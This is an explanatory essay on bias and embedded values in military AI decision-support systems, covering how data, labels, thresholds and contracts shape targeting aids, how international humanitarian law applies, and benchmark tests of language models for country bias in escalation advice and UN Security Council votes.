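# Bias, embedded values and neutrality in military AI decision support

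## How bias and values get into military decision aids

Military decision-support systems are computer programs that give a human decision-maker information, predictions or recommendations but do not carry out the decision. Armed forces have used them since the 1970s. The early ones relied on intricate decision trees that specialists wrote by hand (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Newer ones learn patterns from large collections of data. They identify vehicles in drone footage, sort intercepted calls and rank possible targets. Some include a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, which drafts briefings and answers an officer's questions in plain English.

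Several organisations shape a military decision aid before an officer uses it. A developer, which may be a company or a government agency, trains the underlying model. An integrator, usually a contractor, builds the model into a military platform and connects it to data and users. A state buys the system and decides where to use it. People at each stage make choices that can introduce bias, a systematic tilt in the outputs for or against a group, a country or a kind of action. Their choices can also give the system embedded values, which are preferences about what matters or what is allowed that enter through data, training, settings or terms of use.

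Prejudice in targeting is much older than AI. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute paper, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) cite earlier research on the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. Software that encodes this assumption applies it on a larger scale, and the officer who acts on the output may never see the assumption.

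### What the software does

Armies divide targeting into steps that differ from country to country. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several doctrines into four phases: commanders set goals, staff identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. Software probably does little in the first phase so far, beyond wargames that may indirectly influence the goals. It does much more in the second, where a system may compile a target list by finding people whose daily movements resemble those of known suspects, suggest a munition, or estimate the harm a strike would do to nearby civilians. It can also track a target and report any movement during the mission, and help assess the damage afterwards.

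Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort the software by whether it describes, predicts or prescribes. A descriptive tool labels a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A more advanced tool identifies it with 85% confidence as an enemy tank that poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. That example comes from the preface to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Holland Michel argues that each added task builds into the software more assumptions that a person would otherwise have had to make. The tools are attractive because they are fast. In one experiment he cites, a planning tool cut the time needed to work out a course of action from 16 hours to 20 minutes.

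An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It can contain the same recognition software as a decision-support system and make the same mistakes. If it wrongly marks a civilian or civilian object as a military target (a false positive), it attacks unless something stops it, whereas a person has to act on a decision-support system's false positive before anyone is hurt. Changing modes can move a system from one category to the other. The American Patriot air-defence missile, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages on its own.

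Human review between the screen and the weapon is an uncertain safeguard. Holland Michel describes systems that would merge detection, prediction and planning into one output, leaving the officer only to approve or reject a finished plan. Tools used far from any weapon also matter. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff perform 85 to 90% of targeting, so skewed sorting of intelligence can determine much of the targeting decision before a commander reads a name.

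### One system, from developer to commander

Suppose an army wants to find enemy fighters among the 100,000 adults of a contested region. It orders a system that analyzes phone records and drone video, scores every adult for resemblance to known fighters, and sends an alert when a score passes a set level. Officers can also ask the system for plans through a chat window. This system is hypothetical, but its method of scoring people has a precedent. Skynet, a program of the US National Security Agency, reportedly scored people in Pakistan from mobile-phone records to find couriers for terrorist groups. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the scores informed drone strikes, though probably as one input among several.

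The first value enters when the developer decides what training data to collect. An army has the most data on the places it has watched longest. Blanchard and Bruun describe a dataset that records past targets in a region correctly but is still skewed, because the army had watched some communities more closely and so found more targets there. Data can also leave things out. A model that learned to recognise protected buildings from Western architecture may miss a place of worship in another style, and one that learned from rural scenes may misjudge a city. In the invented region, suppose the phone records come mostly from neighbourhoods where every adult owns a phone. In one poorer district of 20,000 adults, families share phones.

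Next, somebody has to label examples as "combatant" or "civilian" so that the model can learn from them. No sensor measures combatant status. Phone records show how many calls passed between two handsets, but inferring membership of an organisation from those calls requires an assumption, as Holland Michel observes. Another assumption is that each handset has a single user. This fails in the shared-phone district, where a grandmother's record includes her nephew's contacts. The labels probably come from the army's intelligence files, so an officer's earlier suspicion is treated as fact. Whether a man who delivers food to a militia counts as a combatant is a question of law and policy, but a labeller may end up deciding it.

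When developers lack direct evidence, they use proxies, or indirect measures. Blanchard and Bruun warn that age, gender or race may become proxies for combatant status. Deleting those columns does not solve the problem, since a model can recover the same pattern from other data, such as addresses. Behavioral proxies can also mislead badly, because a war correspondent visits the same places and calls the same people as the fighters he writes about. Skynet rated a well-known journalist as more likely to belong to Al Qaeda than many actual members, based on his movements and phone use.

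The chat window runs on a language model, which gets some of its values from fine-tuning. After the general training, developers train the model further on chosen examples of good answers. Some also train it to follow written principles. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, treats training data, fine-tuning and design choices as carrying normative assumptions. If an officer asks for ways to seize a bridge, the answers that the developer's staff rated highly, perhaps with office workers in mind, will partly determine whether the model lists the cautious plan first and how readily it recommends force.

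An armed force can have a model fine-tuned to its own preferences. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, with military doctrine and the law of war in its training data. Fine-tuning of this kind replaces one set of preferences with another. The preferences are easier to see in older planning tools, because a program that searches for the best plan needs a numerical definition of "best". Holland Michel gives the example of a tool that puts speed above every other factor, and notes that with civilians nearby it would be more appropriate to minimise the risk to them.

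The integrator then has to make these parts work for an army. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) is about decisions to go to war, but its account of the integrator's position also applies to targeting. Developers often know little about military affairs and users little about the technology, so the integrator translates between them. When something goes wrong, people blame the design or the user and overlook the integrator. A powerful user may also overrule or dismiss an integrator who works as a contractor.

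For the invented system, the integrator's most important decision is where to set the alert threshold. Lowering it finds more fighters but also flags more civilians. Engineering cannot determine the right threshold, because it depends on how many wrongly flagged civilians the army will accept for each additional fighter it finds. Users may also set alert conditions themselves. Wood and colleagues report that Palantir, an American data-analysis company, claims its MetaConstellation platform can automatically notify operators according to rules they have defined. The score behind an alert can also mislead. It measures how well a case matches earlier patterns, and a small change in how an army gathers its data can make that match unreliable. Holland Michel cites a US Air Force targeting program that appeared to have a 90% success rate when the real rate was closer to 25%.

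A red dot on a map and a paragraph of evidence for and against can be based on the same score but lead users to respond differently, which psychologists call a framing effect. Müller and colleagues recount that users of American military planning software in 2003 kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer, more complex approach on offer. An integrator who gives users what they want decides, in effect, which doubts to leave off the screen. Poor displays and missing data can both contribute to deaths. According to Holland Michel, confusing interfaces contributed to the shooting down of Iran Air 655, an airliner, in 1988. Before the American strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, operators had failed to load a list of protected sites into the attacking aircraft's system.

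Contracts can also build values into a decision aid. A developer's usage policy is the set of contract terms that limit what others may do with its model. If the policy forbade mass surveillance, for instance, the invented army could not use the chat window to search everyone's calls. An "any lawful use" clause instead lets the military use the model for anything the law permits. This clause also embeds a value, because it lets the state alone decide wherever the law leaves a choice open. The American developer Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute on this point over safeguards that Anthropic wanted to keep.

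The army makes the final choices. It decides which region to search and whose phones to record, and these choices alone expose some people to the system's errors and spare others. Its commanders decide whether an alert leads to a second look or to a strike, and they remain bound by the law of war whatever the screen shows. Blanchard and Bruun note that a system that keeps learning from its users may come to reflect their preferences. For example, an officer who approves every alert from one district could train the model to send more of them.

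### What people mean by bias

The system makes statistical errors about families who share phones more often than about their neighbours. An analyst with reliable records of who was a fighter could measure the difference.

A model may prefer some outcomes over others without making a factual mistake. One model might recommend force earlier than another. A model might also show country bias, giving different advice about the same situation depending only on which states are involved. Accuracy tests will miss these preferences because there is no correct answer to compare the advice with. A tester has to change one detail, such as the name of the country, and see whether the advice changes.

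Users bring their own biases, which even a perfectly even-handed program would leave in place. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists action bias (a pull towards doing something), confirmation bias (a preference for evidence that fits what one already believes), framing effects and automation bias (a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking). *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings. How much each bias matters depends on the system. Framing effects and confirmation bias matter a great deal when an officer is reading advice, but perhaps not at all in an automatic defence against incoming missiles.

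Scholars and governments have not agreed on a definition of bias. Blanchard and Bruun find a neutral usage, in which bias is any skew in how a system operates, and a value-laden one, in which it is an unfair skew against a group of people. A self-driving car that was trained in London and drives best there is biased only in the neutral sense. They suggest that states adopt a definition based on unfairness, covering unjustified differences that depend on characteristics such as race, gender and class. That definition fits the case of the misidentified families, but it fits less well with a skew towards one state or towards escalation, which need not single out any social group. The broader, neutral usage is therefore more useful for military advice.

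Bias in the broader sense can also be deliberate. An army may tune a detector to one adversary's vehicles and accept that it performs worse on others. Diplomats in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have argued over whether bias is always unwanted or unintended, and the US Department of Defense has promised steps to "minimize unintended bias", which leaves out the intended kind. But whether a bias is intended is a poor guide to the harm it does. In the invented system, the threshold is deliberate, while the extra false alarms in the poorer district are an unintended result of the phone records. Once an analyst has reported those false alarms and the army has kept the setting, it is hard to keep calling them unintended.

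### A worked example

In a hypothetical region, 2% of adults are fighters, both in the district where people share phones and elsewhere. The system flags 90% of fighters in both areas, but it wrongly flags 3% of civilians in the district and 1% in the rest of the region.

| | District | Rest of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Fighters | 400 | 1,600 |
| Civilians | 19,600 | 78,400 |
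| Fighters flagged | 360 | 1,440 |
| Civilians flagged | 588 | 784 |
| All flagged | 948 | 2,224 |
| Civilians as a share of those flagged | 62% | 35% |

Most of the people on the district's list are civilians, even though the system wrongly flags only 3% of civilians there, because fighters make up just 2% of adults. For each fighter there are 49 civilians, so the system wrongly flags about 1.5 civilians for every 0.9 fighters it correctly flags. Elsewhere, where the false-positive rate is 1%, it wrongly flags about 0.5 civilians for the same 0.9 fighters. If 20% of adults were fighters, there would be only four civilians per fighter, and the same error rates would produce lists that were about 12% civilian in the district and 4% elsewhere. With fighters at 2%, the army would have to cut the false-positive rate to roughly 0.2% for civilians to make up only a tenth of those flagged.

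Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The system makes 1,572 mistakes, including the 200 fighters it misses, so it classifies 98.4% of adults correctly, compared with 98% for a program that flagged nobody.

Both lists include many civilians because fighters are rare, and the unequal error rate makes the district's list worse. A civilian in the district is three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one elsewhere, so the district has a fifth of the region's civilians but 43% of those wrongly flagged. A commander might not notice this disparity. If 6% of the district's adults were fighters and everything else stayed the same, civilians would make up about 34% of the people flagged there, almost the same share as elsewhere. The two lists would then look equally trustworthy, even though each civilian in the district would still face triple the risk.

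An army at war could not fill in this table with confidence. It does not know how many fighters live in a district, and it learns who was a civilian only by investigating, which often happens after a strike and sometimes does not happen at all. Any error rate that a developer or integrator quotes for such a system is therefore measured on people whose status someone had already decided, quite possibly from the same intelligence files that supplied the labels.

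## Legal analysis of what bias does to lawful targeting

The law of war governs attacks but contains no rule about biased software. The rules that matter most here are in a treaty the ICRC publishes as *Additional Protocol I of 1977*. Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 states that had ratified it by June 2025. The United States and Iran had signed but not ratified it, and Israel had not signed it. The treaty's rules on attacks still bind these three states because those rules are also customary law, which applies to every party to a conflict.

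*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in August 2025, examines how bias could lead an army to break these rules. Its authors, Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, reviewed the literature, interviewed five experts, and invited 15 people from governments, industry, universities, civil society and the ICRC to a workshop in Stockholm. The workshop discussed hypothetical cases: attacks on people, attacks on objects, and software that estimates civilian injuries. This method can identify ways a biased output could lead to an unlawful attack. It cannot show how often that happens, because Bruun and Bo tested no system and investigated no strike. The report also cites no court judgment about a biased system.

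SIPRI traces bias to society, to developers' choices and to the way armies use a system. In its examples, software that estimates a weapon's effects on people may treat the male body as the standard, and a model trained on pre-war data will underestimate the number of people with disabilities, who make up about 16% of a population in peacetime but up to 30% during a conflict. In a summary for the ICRC's blog, Bruun and Bo write that civilians may end up "seen as threats – or not seen at all". Mistaking civilians for threats mainly endangers distinction, while overlooking them mainly endangers proportionality.

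### Distinction

Article 48 of the Protocol requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. When the enemy doesn't wear uniforms, an army has to judge people largely by what they do, and software makes that judgment using proxies.

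Suppose a model has learned from intelligence files that fighters use prepaid phone cards and move in groups with rifles. Both are also ordinary among migrant workers in the same region, some of whom hunt together. The model gives a hunting party of these workers a high score. The commander sees the score, or perhaps both indicators listed as if each confirmed the other, and orders a strike on civilians.

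Buildings raise a similar problem. Article 52(2) allows attacks on objects that contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, if destroying them offers a definite military advantage. Experts at the SIPRI workshop compared weapons depots, which are military by nature, with temporary command centres, which are military only by use. To recognise a command centre, software has to interpret people coming and going, and it may mistake a religious gathering for enemy activity. Some of them concluded that a judgement is more vulnerable to bias the more it depends on human behaviour.

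The duty also protects fighters who surrender. In another of the workshop's cases, developers had programmed a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, not to attack when it detected arms raised above the head. Several participants objected that people in different cultures surrender in different ways. Surrender is also rare, so developers have few examples for training the system. Participants broadly agreed that an autonomous weapon with this gap could not lawfully attack people.

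Experts disagreed about how specific a target profile has to be. Some thought that very general profiles conflict with the duty to assess each person individually, while others thought that the law gives armies wide discretion. SIPRI takes the middle position that a criterion falls outside that discretion if it is unreasonable and leads to foreseeable, systematic errors.

Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a school, a house or a place of worship. Neither article sets a percentage at which doubt ends. In the invented district where families share phones, most of the people flagged were civilians, so an alert alone could not have removed the doubt.

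Bias can keep both presumptions from being applied by hiding doubt from the person who has to act on it. A model trained on very few members of a minority may still return a high-confidence score for one of them. With buildings, the problem can start earlier, when the software labels what it detects. If it labels an unfamiliar shrine a "compound", the officer has no reason to consider Article 52(3).

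### Proportionality

Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander must compare the two before the attack, and lawyers judge that comparison by asking what a reasonable military commander would have decided with the same information.

*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the United States and some of its allies have used. If the expected number of civilian deaths is below the cut-off, an officer may be able to approve the strike without asking a superior. The cut-off is itself an embedded value because it sets how many expected deaths an officer may accept alone.

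Suppose an officer needs higher approval for a strike only when the expected deaths exceed a cut-off of ten. Software estimates the number of people in a building from the phones active inside it, and it detects six phones where 18 people live. The officer decides that six deaths would not be excessive given the value of the target. Then drone video shows children in the yard. Dorsey warns of anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one has seen. The officer may therefore raise the estimate only to eight, when the video should have prompted a new count, and approve a strike that kills all 18.

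Those deaths alone do not prove a breach. The rule concerns the harm the officer could reasonably expect, and SIPRI notes that it allows for harm nobody foresaw. The legal question is whether the officer should have realised the count was too low. An army that knew families in the area shared phones would find it hard to argue that the officer could not have been expected to realise this.

Dorsey's main objection would apply even if the civilian count were accurate. She argues that proportionality is a moral and legal judgement about a particular situation, and that software encourages commanders to treat it as arithmetic. But an accurate count is still useful, because an officer who has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage needs to know roughly how many lives are at stake.

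### Precautions

Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimise incidental harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must give effective advance warning where circumstances permit.

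A biased system can undermine each of these steps. An officer who receives an alert about a building may check it against a second database and find that the two agree, but if both copied the same old record, the check will not catch an error in it. Software that takes the male body as its standard may underestimate what a blast does to children and so recommend too large a bomb. An army that warns residents by text message will reach fewer people in a district where families share phones.

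Bias leads to a breach of the duty of precaution more easily than to a breach of the other two, because intent need not be proved and a negligent failure to take reasonable steps may be enough. In SIPRI's analysis, a user breaches this duty, rather than the principle of distinction, by acting on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or further verifying the target. SIPRI also argues that the duty applies to the design of a system, so that training it only on material from Western media outlets could count as negligence. That argument is less secure, since lawyers disagree about what due diligence requires of states in war.

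### Whether bias is itself unlawful

Under the settled rules, bias is usually a cause of unlawful acts rather than an unlawful act itself. A skewed target list that nobody uses breaches neither distinction nor proportionality, because both rules concern attacks. If a biased system contributes to a strike, SIPRI argues that the strike's legality depends largely on whether someone could or should have foreseen the bias. The duty of constant care comes closest to covering the system itself. SIPRI argues that leaving some groups out of a dataset would show a failure of care, because an army has to consider the whole civilian population.

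The rule closest to a ban on bias is the prohibition of "adverse distinction", which forbids discrimination based on race, sex, religion and similar criteria. It clearly protects people in an army's power, such as prisoners. It can also cover uniform treatment that has unequal effects, such as serving every prisoner the same meal regardless of religious dietary rules. Whether the rule applies to targeting is unsettled, since some states and legal experts believe it does but most states have not addressed the question.

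If it did apply, lawyers could test the invented system with the four questions that SIPRI takes from human rights law. The poorer district's civilians fare worse, although they are in the same position as civilians elsewhere in the region. It is less clear that the difference rests on a protected characteristic, because the software sorts people by phone records, not by poverty. The army would also argue that its lack of better data was an objective justification. The outcome would probably depend on whether the army had tried to find some.

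SIPRI's definition covers only unintended bias. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, objects that someone could deliberately program a system to target people with certain markers or identities. Acheson directs the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will and opposes military AI altogether. The definition does omit deliberate bias, but the extreme case is legally simpler than an accident, because an army that deliberately targets civilians violates the principle of distinction whatever tool it uses. Cases between deliberate targeting and accident are harder, as when the army in the invented example keeps its alert threshold after learning of the extra false alarms.

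These rules mostly do not cover country bias. If every target a model proposed were military and the expected civilian harm were never excessive, an army that followed its advice could comply with all three duties, however much the model favoured one state. Other law governs whether a state may use force at all.

### What a commander has to know

The duty to verify extends only to what is feasible. A commander cannot be expected to explain how a model with millions of parameters arrived at a score. It is more realistic to expect the commander to find out where the system tends to fail and whether the present target is such a case.

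Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, ask whether the commander knew, or should have known, about the risk of harm. They apply this test to the American bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. According to press reports and a former intelligence analyst, staff had warned for years that target records were out of date, although internal rules required a review every three to five years. Woodcock and Dorsey conclude that these warnings suggest commanders should have known of the danger. This inference is open to challenge, because a warning inside an intelligence agency may never reach the person who approves a strike. Woodcock and Dorsey recognise that such failures of communication are older than AI, but argue that software makes them worse by hiding where information came from.

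In the invented system, responsibility depends on who knew, or should have known, about the tripled false-positive rate. If the developer's tests reveal it and the army passes the result to its units, a commander who then strikes on an alert alone has ignored a known weakness. If the integrator left the result out of the manual, the commander may have acted reasonably, and the failure lies with the people who prepared the system for use. If nobody ran the test, the case depends on what the army should have known. Without that standard, an army could protect itself by never testing its systems. Ignorance would be a weak defence by now, because a 2022 British defence ministry paper quoted by SIPRI already named skewed datasets as a risk in military AI.

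The standard may also change with practice. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that if very fast operations become normal, lawyers will come to regard hurried checks as reasonable and more civilian deaths as honest mistakes. The law would then require less care from commanders because their software had left them less time to take it.

### Biased officers and biased software

Acheson cites American "signature strikes" as a warning about AI. In these strikes, drone operators attacked people because of their observed behaviour, without substantial intelligence about who they were. If software made fewer targeting mistakes of this kind than officers do, it could save lives even if it were still biased. Dorsey, a critic of these systems, accepts that some could help prevent violations.

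Bruun and Bo reply that the speed, scale and opacity of AI make bias more dangerous. One officer's false assumption affects the strikes that officer plans, and a colleague with a different background may challenge it. The same assumption in a model can affect every unit that uses the model on the same day. A second unit that checks the result with its own copy will get the same wrong answer. Woodcock and Dorsey add that people and machines produce decisions together, so it is wrong to compare them as competitors.

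One advantage of uniform errors is that engineers can study them by rerunning a model on thousands of past cases, which nobody can do with a headquarters staff. A correction can also reach every unit at once, whereas retraining thousands of officers takes years. Scale therefore makes unmeasured bias much worse, but may make bias easier to reduce if an army measures it. None of these authors compares the error rates of officers with and without software, so legal argument alone cannot settle whether officers kill fewer civilians with it or without it.

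Article 57 requires armies to take all feasible precautions, so an army cannot excuse careless use of software by showing that its officers used to be just as careless. The same duty can also favour using AI. If an army had a tool that reliably found civilians whom its officers missed, leaving it unused would be difficult to reconcile with that duty.

### The proposed remedies

SIPRI considers bias impossible to remove entirely, and it concedes that none of the measures it proposes applies only to bias. Several could start with the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. SIPRI suggests that reviewers check whether the training data suit the place where the system will be used, and compare the system's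 outputs across demographic groups.

This is probably the most practical of the proposals, because engineers and lawyers can do the work before anyone relies on the system. But it has gaps. The article does not mention software that only gives advice, so a state could argue that a decision-support system needs no review. The treaty duty does not bind the United States, Israel or Iran, and it does not require states to publish their findings. A review also loses much of its value once the army moves the system to another region or the model learns from new data.

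Better data would help, but to correct the phone records in the invented district, the army would have to find out who uses each handset, which means closer surveillance of families it already watches. Some of SIPRI's experts gave the same warning about local data in general. Many military systems also build on general-purpose models from private companies, whose developers may not know where an army will use those models.

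SIPRI wants operators to know what the training data contained, how people labelled them and how the system performed in tests. Companies treat such data as trade secrets, and some technical experts doubt that anyone can adequately audit machine learning. A few government representatives said they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but SIPRI could not tell how widely states share that view. A table of error rates for each group would reveal fewer trade secrets than the training data would, and a commander could use it more easily.

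SIPRI also recommends training officers to detect bias. But an officer sees one alert at a time, and unequal error rates appear only when someone counts many cases, so detecting them is a job for analysts who track results across a whole campaign. SIPRI leaves open whether detecting bias would overburden users in a fast operation. It also proposes more diverse development teams, with gender and cultural advisers. Such teams could catch a mistaken proxy early, but SIPRI warns that these efforts can become merely symbolic if the advisers have no power to change anything.

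The most important safeguard for decision-support systems is checking their outputs against other sources, but this takes the time that armies buy the software to save. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets struck in 96 hours during recent American operations, roughly one every 70 seconds. Many teams work in parallel, so the figure does not measure how long anyone spent on a single target. It does indicate roughly how many analysts an army would need if each target required an independent second source.

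Governments disagree about how binding measures against bias should be. Bruun and Bo argue that such measures may already be a legal obligation, because the law requires active steps to reduce civilian harm. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on lethal autonomous weapons from a UN group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS), uses weaker language. It lists measures against unintended bias and automation bias among those that states "should" take in addition to their legal obligations. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. That November, opposition from the United States and Russia kept a UN conference from agreeing on a treaty mandate, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The 2025 draft defines its subject as weapons that identify, select and engage targets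 without an operator's intervention, so a treaty on those terms would not have covered decision-support systems.

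## Tests of language models on foreign policy and simulated war

The law of war hardly covers country bias, but researchers can test language models for it. Most published tests use commercial models and invented crises. The results therefore apply to models as developers sell them to general customers, before an integrator has adapted them for an army.

### The name-swap test

The basic method is to hold a scenario fixed and change only the states in it. Suppose a patrol boat from one state rams a fishing vessel from another, and the tester asks a model whether the second state should respond with a diplomatic protest or armed force. The tester asks 200 times with a Russian boat ramming an American vessel, then 200 times with the states swapped. If the model recommends force to the United States 120 times and to Russia 80 times, the rates are 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

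Language models often answer the same question differently each time, so the tester has to rule out chance. With 200 answers per version, a model that treated the two states alike would produce a gap of more than 10 percentage points only about one time in twenty. A 20-point gap is very unlikely to be chance with that many answers, but chance could easily produce one with only 20 answers per version.

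The meaning of the gap is less clear, because a country's name brings in what the model has learned about that country, including facts relevant to the decision. The United States has a larger navy and more allies than Russia, so a sensible human adviser might recommend force to it more readily.

Fictional countries help to separate a model's knowledge from its preferences. A tester can first swap two invented names with no description attached. If the answer moves by 3 or 4 points, that is roughly how much the model's answers vary for no good reason. The tester can then give one invented state America's navy and alliances and the other Russia's. Suppose the model recommends force to the first in 55% of cases and to the second in 43%, and that the gap was 20 points when the real countries were named. About 12 of those 20 points then come from circumstances that an adviser could defend considering,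 and about 8 come from the names.

Even those 8 points might not reflect prejudice, because the description may have left out something relevant, such as how the two states behaved in earlier disputes. The description may also have been so detailed that the model recognised the real countries, in which case some of the 12 points reflect prejudice.

Averages can also hide bias. If a model recommends force more readily for the United States than for other countries in half the scenarios and less readily in the other half, the gaps cancel out, so a careful tester reports their size as well as their direction. *PowerBench* (2026) does this for refusals. It tests 24 models on requests that would shift power, each with a user from one country and a target in another, and measures how far the gaps exceed what chance would produce. It also separates the effect of the user's country from that of the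 target's, which simply swapping the two countries would not do. The target's country mattered more for some kinds of request, which produced a bias against the United States, while the user's country mattered more for another kind, which produced a bias in its favour.

### The CSIS and Scale AI benchmark

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, put 400 scenarios to seven language models. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and software to AI developers and the American military. Postdoctoral and doctoral researchers wrote 100 scenarios for each of four domains:

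- Escalation, where a state in a dispute can use force, threaten it or hold back.
- Intervention, which ranges from disaster relief to toppling a foreign government.
- Cooperation, which concerns joining, breaking and enforcing agreements.
- Alliance dynamics, where a state can balance against a rising power, side with it, leave the job to others or seek dominance itself.

In one escalation scenario, Actor A has declared a border treaty void, calling it unequal, while Actor B considers the matter settled. The disputed area holds important natural resources, so B's position goes against A's interests. A can accept it or rush troops into the area in the hope of negotiating a better border. The researchers replaced A and B with real pairs of countries, such as India and Pakistan or the United States and Mexico, in both orders. Such substitutions turned the 400 scenarios into 66,473 questions.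 Most scenarios produced fewer than 100 questions and a few produced more than 1,500, so the researchers calculated a rate for each scenario and averaged those rates.

The models were GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, Mixtral 8x22B from the French company Mistral, and Qwen2 72B from the Chinese company Alibaba. They differed most on escalation, the only domain where the differences between models were statistically significant. Qwen2 and the smaller Llama recommended force most often, while GPT-4o and Claude recommended it much less often. The smaller Llama chose force at a rate 26.36% higher than the larger one, so an integrator who switched to the smaller model to save money would also have changed the advice.

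The number of options also affected the models' recommendations. Gemini was among the more escalatory models when it had to choose between force and no force, but when the researchers added a threat of force as a middle option, it mostly chose the threat. In the intervention scenarios, every model recommended a major intervention less often once a smaller one was available. Whoever sets the options in an officer's decision-support software therefore helps determine how aggressive its recommendations are.

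The researchers focused their country comparison on the United States, Britain, China, Russia and India. When given two options, Gemini, Qwen2 and the smaller Llama recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, Russia or India. The models were also generally less likely to recommend intervention to China and Russia. They gave uncooperative advice to China, Russia and India somewhat more often than to the United States and Britain, although every model recommended cooperation to each of the five countries more than 75% of the time.

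CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a summary for policymakers, reports that all the models were more likely to advise the United States, Britain and France to escalate than to advise Russia or China to do so. The technical paper's main comparison covers five countries but not France, so the claim about France rests on the summary.

These country results are weaker evidence than a strict name swap would be, because some scenarios applied to only some countries and the opponents differed. In the border scenario, the United States faces Mexico while Russia faces China, so a model might recommend force to the United States but not to Russia because of the opponent. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the analysis using only the scenarios all five states shared, and the results were largely the same. But they still compared real countries, so nobody can tell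 how much of the gap comes from differences in power and circumstance.

The cause is also uncertain. The CSIS summary attributes the difference to the training data. In the technical paper, Jensen and colleagues suggest only that the type of government might influence the advice, and add that they can draw no strong conclusions.

The result is more than simple favouritism towards one side, because it could distort an American officer's planning in two ways. An officer who consulted such a model would receive advice tilted towards force. If the officer then used the model to play Russia in a planning exercise, and it showed the same tendency in that role, it would make Russia look more restrained than it might be. The two errors would reinforce each other, since an attack would seem both more advisable and less likely to provoke a violent reply.

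Jensen and colleagues conclude that armed forces should test models on their own tasks and fine-tune them before using them in high-stakes work. This advice is reasonable, although Scale AI, one of the study's partners, had a commercial interest in it. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, the company supplied the American military with Defense Llama, a fine-tuned version of a Meta model, for planning.

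The researchers tested the closed models in December 2024, and developers have since replaced all seven. An updated version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), adds DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that joined the more escalatory group and is also now out of date. The benchmark is still good evidence that models from the same period can differ widely on the use of force, but it doesn't reliably show which model an army should avoid today.

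### Votes in the UN Security Council

*As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, a paper by Choi, Choi and colleagues for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), tests models against the records of the UN Security Council. Unlike an invented border crisis, a real vote provides a correct answer to compare with the model's. The Council has five permanent members, and any of them can block a resolution by voting against it. The researchers took 66 draft resolutions that failed between 2013 and 2024, told each model to act as the representative of a permanent member, and compared its votes with the real ones. The table gives votes for, against and abstaining, in that order. The models' figures are rounded averages of three runs, so some do not add up to 66.

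| Country | Actual votes | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33 / 27 / 6 | 49 / 11 / 5 | 56 / 8 / 1 | 53 / 3 / 10 |
| Britain | 34 / 16 / 16 | 60 / 2 / 4 | 63 / 3 / 0 | 61 / 2 / 3 |
| France | 40 / 15 / 11 | 61 / 2 / 3 | 64 / 1 / 1 | 62 / 0 / 4 |
| Russia | 32 / 32 / 2 | 3 / 63 / 0 | 32 / 29 / 5 | 37 / 13 / 16 |
| China | 33 / 12 / 21 | 7 / 46 / 12 | 48 / 8 / 10 | 43 / 1 / 22 |

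GPT-4o-mini exaggerated Russia's opposition. Voting as Russia, it rejected 63 drafts, almost half of which Russia had supported. Llama's totals for Russia were close to the real ones. All three models greatly overstated the Western members' support for drafts and missed most of the American votes against them.

Choi and colleagues treat extra votes in favour as a positive bias towards a country. That label needs care, because a state can have good reasons to oppose a draft. A diplomat trying to predict a vote would be misled as much by an overly friendly picture of the United States as by an overly hostile picture of Russia.

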